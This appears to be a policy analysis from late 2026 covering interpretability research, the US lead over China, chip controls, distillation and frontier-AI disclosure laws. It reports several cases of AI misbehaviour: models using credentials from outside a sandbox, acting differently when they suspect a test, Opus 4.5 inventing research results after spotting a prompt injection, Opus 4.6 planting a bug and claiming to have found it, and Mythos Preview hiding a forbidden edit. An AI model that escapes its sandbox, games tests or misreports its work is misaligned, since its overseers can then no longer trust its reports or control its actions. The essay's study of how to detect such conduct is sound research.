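By November the need was greater. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in only 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, also voiced more suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement might be real, or the models might be better at spotting tests. Repeating the sandbox scenarios with the suspicion suppressed would be a good way to find out which.

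### How much understanding to aim for

The disappointments of early 2025 set off an argument about the field's goal. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott attacked that goal in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compared neural networks to the weather and the brain, complex systems that people don't understand by tracing every part. They argued that any explanation of a huge model short enough for a person to follow would leave out nearly everything. They preferred to work from the top down, studying broad patterns of activity that correspond to things like honesty.

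The same month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued more narrowly in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that it is harder to show that a model isn't deceptive than to catch one that is, because deception could be in whatever part of the model the tools leave unexplained. He recommended the mix of imperfect checks mentioned earlier rather than reliance on behavioural tests, which have their own blind spots.

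How much an internal scan adds to a behavioural test depends on whether they miss the same models. Suppose each misses 20% of deceptive models. Together they miss 4% if their failures are unrelated, but still 20% if they fail on the same models. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging because the internal tool was useful where the behavioural test had failed.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had made this its policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposed starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring success on a task that people care about. Smith and colleagues had argued similarly in March that a decent approximation of a model might be enough to tell whether the model was faking good behaviour.

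Others thought the retreat was premature, including Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who responded with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. OpenAI had trained small models with very few internal connections, and researchers could trace the complete circuit for simple tasks. This shows that fully understanding a small network is a realistic goal, but whether the approach can work for a frontier model is unknown, because models with so few connections are much less efficient to train.

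The 2026 results have mostly supported the pragmatists. Researchers didn't need to understand Sonnet 4.5 as a whole to learn that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test. But the lens does draw on the ambitious tradition, since it began as a general theory of how models hold and use concepts, and its use in audits developed from that theory.

This argument affects how much time to ask for. A pragmatic programme improves steadily, so a six-month slowdown would produce some results. But under a rule that nobody may build a stronger model until people understand the current ones, researchers would have to come close to the ambitious goal, and nobody can say whether that would take three years or thirty years.

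### Where the 2027 target stands

When Amodei announced Anthropic's aim of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027, he didn't specify how to test whether it had been met, and no agreed test seems to have appeared since. A test would need a list of problems to define "most" and a detection rate to define "reliably". The deadline is also vague, because "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

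Researchers already have what they need to test what interpretability can detect. One team could take, say, fifty models and plant various flaws in some of them and none in the others. Several independent teams could then audit the models without access to the training data, and be scored on the share of flaws they found at a fixed rate of false alarms. Repeating the test every six months with new flaws would show how fast the tools are improving. There is currently no chart of that progress, as there is for model capabilities.

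Tools that pass this test might still miss flaws that arise naturally rather than being planted. Researchers could partly address this by running the tools on an early version of a real model, such as the early Mythos Preview, before anyone looked at its behaviour, and then checking whether the tools had flagged the problems that later turned up in use.

By those standards, the target looks unmet in late 2026. Researchers have used the tools to find planted objectives in a handful of models, expose test awareness in several products, and explain particular misdeeds after the fact. This is well beyond what existed in April 2025. But nobody has published a detection rate across many models, and the best lens admittedly misses whatever a model does without concepts that can be put into words.

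Amodei expected that interpretability scans would probably become a formal part of testing the most capable models. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists interpretability alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Interpretability has become a regular source of evidence, but it is not yet enough by itself to clear a model for release.

### What more time would buy

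The record so far suggests that interpretability researchers don't need stronger models for most of their methods. If they did, a slowdown would be of little use. DeepMind found the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders on a model with nine billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues needed only a thousand texts to build their lens, which worked on several generations of Claude and on open models. The 2025 auditing game and the 2026 lens share a test model. Researchers could have done much of this work earlier if somebody had thought of it.

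New models give researchers new behaviour to study. Transformer attributes the audacity of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour to its greater capabilities, and a weaker model would have given researchers fewer cover-ups to study. Test awareness is also a bigger problem in 2026 than it was when models barely noticed tests. This supports Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early for research on deception. It is a much weaker argument against slowing down now, because models that hide their misbehaviour already exist and researchers could still study them.

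For researchers outside the companies, access to models may matter more than time. The only team that failed in the auditing game couldn't see inside the model, and outsiders usually can't see inside frontier models either. Giving them access would increase how much research gets done each month without delaying anything.

AI systems could also do more of the research themselves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic had said in September that it saw no sustained doubling, which is compatible with 1.9. It also said then that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its researchers.

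The table gives rough estimates of how many months the leader would have to wait beyond 2027 with such a speedup. The estimates use the earlier assumptions that in April 2025 a reliable MRI was five or ten years away at the pace of that time, and that powerful AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027. They also assume that interpretability kept to its 2025 pace until late October 2026 and sped up after that.

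| Speed of research from late October 2026 | MRI five years away | MRI ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28 months | 88 months |
| 1.9 times | 8 months | 40 months |
| 3 times | none | 20 months |

If the optimistic dates are right, automation shortens the wait from impossibly long to one that fits within a two-year lead. If the pessimistic dates are right, automation still shortens the wait enormously, but not by enough unless the speedup is at the top of METR's range and the leading country uses nearly its whole lead.

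But METR's estimate is for AI research in general, and the same assistants also speed up the development of stronger models. If the forecast of 2027 didn't already allow for that, a speedup of 1.9 times would bring powerful AI forward to about June 2027. The wait in the five-year case would then be nearly 15 months instead of 8. Automation therefore makes a slowdown more valuable, because a company that has stopped racing can use its AI researchers for interpretability while the date of powerful AI stays the same.

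Somebody also has to check what the automated researchers report. In one of Anthropic's audits, Opus 4.5 was free to look up anything and chose recent interpretability research. It received fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", so the model had recognised the trick, but it didn't mention this and told the user about interpretability progress it had made up. In another case, Gurnee and colleagues watched Opus 4.6 fail to find a bug in some software, insert one itself and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course.

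Interpretability is an especially bad field for such an assistant. Human researchers who were trying to be careful repeatedly believed results that vanished when compared with a simple probe. If an AI produced a thousand promising results a week, people or trustworthy machines would have to make a thousand such comparisons.

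## Measurements of the American lead and the effect of chip controls

Even if Amodei's optimistic dates are right and AI makes interpretability research 1.9 times faster, American companies would have to wait about eight months for a reliable inspection. In his plan, they would use their lead over China to wait, and he hoped well-enforced chip controls would extend that lead to one or two years. In late 2026, most estimates put the lead at around six or seven months.

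### How to measure a lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each day, Epoch measures the gap as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model released by that day. It treats scores within a point of each other as equal. For instance, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That was the widest gap between 2023 and the end of 2025. The narrowest was four months, and the average was seven.

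This method is backward-looking, but a company considering a slowdown needs to know when China will match today's best American model. The two answers are the same only if both countries keep improving at the same speed. If the pace of Chinese progress suddenly halved, a Chinese developer seven months behind would need 14 months to reach today's American level.

Release dates also tend to make the lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. For this reason, ChinaTalk raises Epoch's figure from seven months to nine in a December 2026 analysis of what would happen if America slowed down.

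Models also arrive at irregular intervals, so the gap shrinks when a Chinese model is released and grows again with the next American one. Epoch AI's comparison of closed models with open-weight ones (models that anyone can download, including nearly all the leading Chinese ones) shows how much this affects estimates of the gap. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by eight points on average, or four months based on release dates. But it also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months.

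Other measures give roughly similar gaps, though they differ on the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight Chinese models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

That July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which looked closer still. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But developers choose which benchmarks to publish. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind in hacking skills, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

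By November, the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* thought it might reach nine months. It reported a score of 65 for the best public American model on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined benchmark, and 47 for the best Chinese one. (The index had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.)

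These figures describe only the most capable models, but a country can also benefit from using slightly weaker models more widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories collect industrial data with little need for advanced chips. Even successful controls on training compute might not remove that advantage.

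### What copying is worth

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the lead from chips instead of test scores. According to ChinaTalk, the institute found that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If capabilities keep growing with compute as they have in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to the one Epoch observes.

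These figures imply a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute advantage is worth about three and a quarter months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage) − gain from distillation

With an advantage of 16 and a gain of 6.5 months, the lead is 6.5 months. By the same rule, distillation is worth two doublings. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to having four times as many chips.

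American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve hard problems and learns from its successes. Distillation saves so much compute because a follower can train on the resulting solutions without repeating the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

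DeepSeek was copying its own model in that case, so the result shows how well the technique works but not how much Chinese companies take from American companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The 6.5-month estimate is still rough, because the institute had little evidence to calibrate it on, mainly experiments like DeepSeek's. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's improvement and credits changes to the model's architecture. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, notes that Elon Musk told a court that distillation was standard practice across the industry. She also cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who thinks it is probably an exaggeration that everyone in China with a back-door account is using it for systematic copying. Saif Khan of the Centre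 for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, to at most about a year.

ChinaTalk suspects that the advantage of following is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only part of that advantage. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less money, and concentrate on ideas that have already worked for others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information.

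American companies have started to defend their models against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model recognises as distillation and refuses to answer. The company says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

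Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

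Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude writes software, it edits files and runs tests on the user's own computer, where the user can record what it does. A Chinese developer can train a model on those actions without seeing Claude's reasoning, then check the resulting code by running it. One company's campaign to copy coding skills accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure, in February 2026. Such copying is worrying because a model that codes well can help build its successor or break into other people's systems.

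A US House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation, and in July 2026 President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, DW reports. Researchers at Fudan University think the United States is using the issue of distillation to unite its companies and politicians behind a common agenda.

### How many months a slowdown could use

The table assumes that American companies want to stay at least three months ahead of China throughout a slowdown, and that China keeps improving at its present speed. It therefore subtracts three months from each of four estimates of the American lead. The last estimate comes from Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) and assumes that the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation.

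| Estimate | Lead in months | Months left after a reserve of three |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's average | 7 | 4 |
| Epoch's average plus two months for unreleased models | 9 | 6 |
| Lead from compute, with distillation blocked | 13 | 10 |
| Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 | 12 to 24 | 9 to 21 |

Interpretability needs eight months in the optimistic case, so a ten-month lead would be enough but a four-month lead would not. Of these figures, only the top of Anthropic's range is anywhere near the 20 to 40 months needed in the pessimistic case.

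The three-month reserve is arbitrary, and choosing a well-founded one is partly a political problem. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a longer lead how long it had to be before the United States could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects no lead would feel long enough, because people keep finding other Chinese strengths to worry about. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without more advanced chips.

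The table also assumes that China would progress at the same speed whatever American companies did. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the size of the gap matters less than what would happen to it during an American slowdown. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and those that depend on the United States. The second kind should grow more slowly if there is less to copy.

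This is the main reason ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. It considers two policies. Under the first, the government limits what companies can use to build models, such as compute or AI researchers. That would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. Under the second, companies keep building models but test each one for longer before releasing it. If learning from American releases saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay those releases by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap may not shrink at all.

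The institute's figures give rough limits for an extreme version of the first policy, in which American companies stop improving their models completely. Using only its own resources, China would reach their level after about 13 months. Distillation would bring it close sooner, but copying a model does not by itself produce a better one, so China would overtake between seven and 13 months after the stop began. With three months held in reserve, the stop could last between four and ten months.

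The upper limit is the same ten months as in the table because both calculations use the same 6.5 months. Blocking distillation makes China start further behind, but it also removes the reason for China to slow down when the United States does, so American companies can't count those months twice.

A blockade might also weaken China's dependence in the long run. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report, he thought that by copying Claude, ByteDance could at best keep closing the gap and would find it difficult to surpass Claude. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. If other companies drew the same conclusion, an American slowdown several years later would affect them less.

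There are other reasons to be cautious about the ChinaTalk argument. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that China keeps what it gains from distilling each generation of models, so those gains would not disappear when American companies slowed down. Chinese developers could keep studying the models already available. They could also steal an unreleased model, and would have more time to do so the longer a company kept it in-house. Delaying a release gives a company time to test a dangerous model but does not delay the model's creation.

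Moving compute to safety research might use up less of the American lead than stopping. By the rule above, American companies that gave half of their compute to safety would lose about three and a quarter months of their lead. They could then keep that split without losing more, as long as their compute kept growing at the usual speed. A complete stop would use up the same amount after three and a quarter months, and the loss would keep growing. But interpretability research might not be able to use such a large share of compute well.

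### What the controls have done since 2022

The controls have changed direction several times, as the main steps show.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the first ones |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling China the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April to July 2025 | The government blocks the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then reverses its decision |
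| January 2026 | Approval for sales of the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for large amounts of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Nvidia quickly adapted to the early rules by building the H800 and then the H20, which stayed just below the limits. About a million Nvidia chips, mostly these two models, entered China legally in 2024. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 comparable chips that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

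When the United States allowed sales of the H200 in 2026, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it, to protect its own industry. Companies bought over a million gaming and design cards instead, which fall just under the American limits.

Other chips reach China illegally. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Enforcement can make a difference. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

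Renting servers abroad was easier, and it was largely legal until November 2026. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each engineer carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model in Malaysia and fly home with it.

By late 2026, rented chips made up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The November rule could therefore do more than the earlier ones. Lin explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some data centres that already serve Chinese companies will need a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

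The first effects appeared within weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu had expected to release its next flagship model in November, but a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. The president of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, told analysts that training would slow.

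These companies may have reason to exaggerate, since officials are still deciding whom to license. The largest have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and all of them can look for intermediaries in countries with weaker enforcement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing rented compute would mainly affect large training runs for new flagship models, while measures against distillation would slow the smaller updates between them.

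A handful of bills to further restrict China's access to chips were still before Congress in December 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology of this kind. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands to match American restrictions on chipmaking machines.

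It is hard to say how much of the present lead comes from the controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. By the earlier rule, this would account for only about two months of the lead. The same analysis cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, which would account for more than six months. On those figures, most of the compute gap comes from Chinese companies having less money.

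But the controls may also be a reason for the low spending, since companies have little reason to raise billions of dollars for chips that no one is allowed to sell them. In his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Chan named both the controls and a shortage of capital as limits on Chinese companies. The estimate of two months is therefore probably too low, but it is still a reason to doubt that the controls account for the whole lead.

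### Whether controls help China become self-reliant

Critics have long warned that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the United States will have lost both sales and leverage. Market figures offer some support for this warning. Huawei's share of China's AI chip market roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI chips in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

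A large share of a small supply can still leave China far behind, however. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Feith writes in an analysis for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips are also five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. China has begun making a type of fast memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable.

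Anthropic replies to the critics that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. The Chinese government launched the Made in China 2025 programme and a large national chip fund years earlier, and China still can't make enough advanced chips. The H200 episode supports this. When the United States offered to sell a better chip, the Chinese government chose to protect its own manufacturers, so lifting the controls would probably not end its efforts to replace American technology.

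The controls may still affect those efforts. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia chips, and a government can more easily make them switch when the alternative is smuggling. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already worked with Huawei to adapt their models to its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether such systems can handle long training runs.

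The critics and supporters may be right about different periods. China is unlikely to replace American chips by 2028, so the controls can delay China during the years that Amodei cares about most. If powerful AI arrives much later than he expects, China may be closer behind and harder to restrain. This makes it risky to impose the strictest controls early and postpone the slowdown that the controls were meant to allow.

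### Whether a year or two is within reach

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States has the lead of one or two years that Amodei hoped for in 2025. The rule from the Institute for Progress figures gives a rough idea of what achieving that lead would take. The table uses a value of 6.5 months for distillation throughout.

| Situation | American compute advantage | Lead with distillation | Lead without distillation |
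|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 16 times | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| No rented or smuggled chips | 29 times | 9 months | 16 months |
| China has only the chips it makes | 50 times | 12 months | 18 months |
| Enough for two years | 170 times | 17.5 months | 24 months |

The second row excludes the 45% of Chinese compute that is rented or smuggled. The third uses 80,000 Hours' estimate that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. This row is an extreme case, because American chips will still provide about two-thirds of Chinese compute at the end of 2027, and China can keep using those it already owns.

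A year therefore looks achievable if the United States either stops most distillation or almost completely cuts off foreign chips. Two years would need much more than the measures now in force. Anthropic's own paper cites a study in which stricter controls give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The rule turns this into about 11 months without distillation, slightly less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. (The study compares whole countries and the institute compares leading companies, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable.)

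Anthropic has two arguments for expecting more than this. Developers need a certain amount of compute to distil effectively, so a severe chip shortage would also make copying harder. And as AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more artificial researchers, who may find improvements that widen its lead further. The second effect is plausible, but we can't estimate its size from the past relationship between compute and capabilities. And a lead that reaches two years only because companies have let AI improve itself at full speed would come too late for the purpose Amodei had in mind.

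### The race between American companies

All of these estimates compare the best American model with the best Chinese one. But an American company also has domestic competitors, and judging by the formal models, the nearest rival may matter more than the most feared one. Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025 put domestic and Chinese rivals on one scale. The last column converts points into months at 14 points a year.

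| Developer | Best model | Index score | Months behind Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 3.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba, the best Chinese developer | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 7.5 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so Google may not have been first. The leader can also change quickly. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google overtook OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained first place with o3 sixteen days later. By November 2026, Anthropic had the leading public model on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese developer.

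Suppose that at the end of 2025 Google had decided to use four months of the lead to slow down, keeping three in reserve. If its American competitors had carried on as before, OpenAI would have passed it in under two months and Anthropic shortly before the four months were up. Google would have ended up third, and the United States as a whole would have been no closer to slowing down. To keep its place, Google would have needed at least OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down with it.

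One company's restraint would not slow China much either. The ChinaTalk argument works only if there are fewer new American models to copy, and Chinese developers can copy whichever one is best. If Google stopped, they could still copy GPT and Claude.

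## What disclosure laws have made companies reveal

A company that slows down alone falls behind its domestic competitors, and it takes a similar risk when it spends time and money on safety work that they skip. In 2025 Amodei hoped that requiring American companies to publish their safety practices would create a "race to the top" in which they adopted interpretability together, without a law prescribing how to inspect a model.

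### How publishing could change what competitors do

As Mowshowitz explains it, the phrase means that a company shows a responsible practice is workable, then uses market-like pressure to get others to copy it. It doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei's main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

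Disclosure laws are aimed at companies that would rather say nothing, but economists have a standard argument that silence may not protect them anyway. Suppose five companies inspect their models before release, and their methods would catch 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and none of the dangerous ones. If nobody publishes a figure, customers assume each company catches the average, which is 40%. The two best companies therefore gain by publishing theirs. Customers can then work out that the other three average 20%, so the company at 40% publishes too, and then the one at 20%. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its methods would catch none.

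The argument works only if outsiders can check the figures and the figures all measure the same thing. Interpretability doesn't yet meet either condition, because there is no agreed test of its tools. A company can write that it examined its model's internals and found nothing worrying, but readers can't tell whether the search was thorough.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were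 involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the governor signed a weaker text than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. She signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says the act is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their fees will pay for a new office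 to enforce the law.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its drafters said they assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. The dates in the table come from the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

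| Rules | Who has the main duties | Since when | Inspection of a model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2027 | Not part of the framework and reporting duties, which match California's |
| EU code | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Evaluators get access to internal activity "as appropriate" |

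Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A company could meet those duties in either state with behavioural tests alone.

The EU code comes closest to covering interpretability. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's activations, the internal activity that interpretability tools read, among the things evaluators may need to see. Under the code, outside evaluators should get the same access as the company's own. That could make a real difference, as the 2025 auditing game suggested. But the code doesn't require evaluators to use this access, and its examples of evaluation methods, which range from question sets to simulated attacks, don't include interpretability.

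The code could become more demanding without anyone rewriting it. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If inspecting a model's internals became reliable, a signatory that didn't do it would struggle to claim it was keeping its promise. Signatories must also describe the limits of their safety measures, and the code gives the example of training on bad behaviour that makes later instances harder to detect. Amodei had warned of much the same problem with training against interpretability tools.

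The code also describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had ten to test Opus 5.5, though it may not have been working under the code.

### Who gets to see the information

Much of what companies disclose is useful to regulators but never reaches competitors or customers. Under the EU code, the full report on a model goes to the EU's AI Office. The company publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. In California, companies can redact trade secrets. Their regular summaries of the dangers from models they use internally are confidential, and the public has no right to see their incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish yearly figures on incidents, but it won't name anyone, so the figures can't hurt a particular company's reputation.

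The incident rules may even favour companies that monitor their models less closely. Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it.

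Without interpretability tools, for instance, Anthropic might not have noticed anything to consider reporting when an early version of Mythos Preview covered up its forbidden edit, though the episode may well have been too minor for the law to apply. New York's law will require developers to report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. That is a lower standard, but a company that never looks inside its models will still have fewer grounds to believe one has.

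### What changed, and whether the laws caused it

Companies converged on publishing safety frameworks before the laws existed. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made this an industry best practice. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, also said that many large companies had volunteered to write safety plans. But in a statement quoted in Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, he argued that no law required them to have a plan or to follow it.

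SB 53 also lets a company meet its reporting duty with a system card, which Anthropic was already publishing. The law may therefore do more to stop companies from abandoning good practices than to spread new ones. That would be valuable but hard to observe, because it depends on what companies would have done without the law.

Anthropic has the clearest record on interpretability. Its first system card with interpretability tests, for Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect. Companies' duties under EU law had begun in August, but the EU's code didn't call for such tests, and Anthropic had announced its interpretability target in April. So the laws probably didn't cause Anthropic to start these tests.

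It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have interpretability researchers, but that doesn't show that they inspect every model before release. None of the rules requires a company to mention interpretability, so a company that leaves it out of a filing may or may not have inspected its model.

Some of these companies have accepted common standards for evaluation. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's list of signatories, says that Google and OpenAI signed the EU code and that xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter. But companies can meet those standards in very different ways. Mowshowitz has found the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, alarming and enlightening, and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. He worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a similar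 legal requirement without revealing much. This is one reader's judgement of how candid the companies are, and it doesn't show which of them use interpretability.

A convincing study would compare what all five companies filed before and after each law took effect. Even if all five were using interpretability by late 2026, disclosure might not be the reason. Models had become better at recognising when they were being tested, which gave every developer a reason to want evidence from inside the models. It is therefore unproven that light rules would spread interpretability, and the rules had little to do with the one clear case of a company adopting it.

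### A second framework for the law

Mowshowitz also accuses Anthropic of treating SB 53 as a formality. The company already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law. He thinks this shows Anthropic will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if necessary.

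A company can have honest reasons for having two documents, and Amodei gave one in June 2026, although he wasn't answering this charge. He said that when Anthropic wrote fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, it risked spending 95% of its compliance effort on things that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest dangers. A company can correct a voluntary policy more easily than legislators can correct a law.

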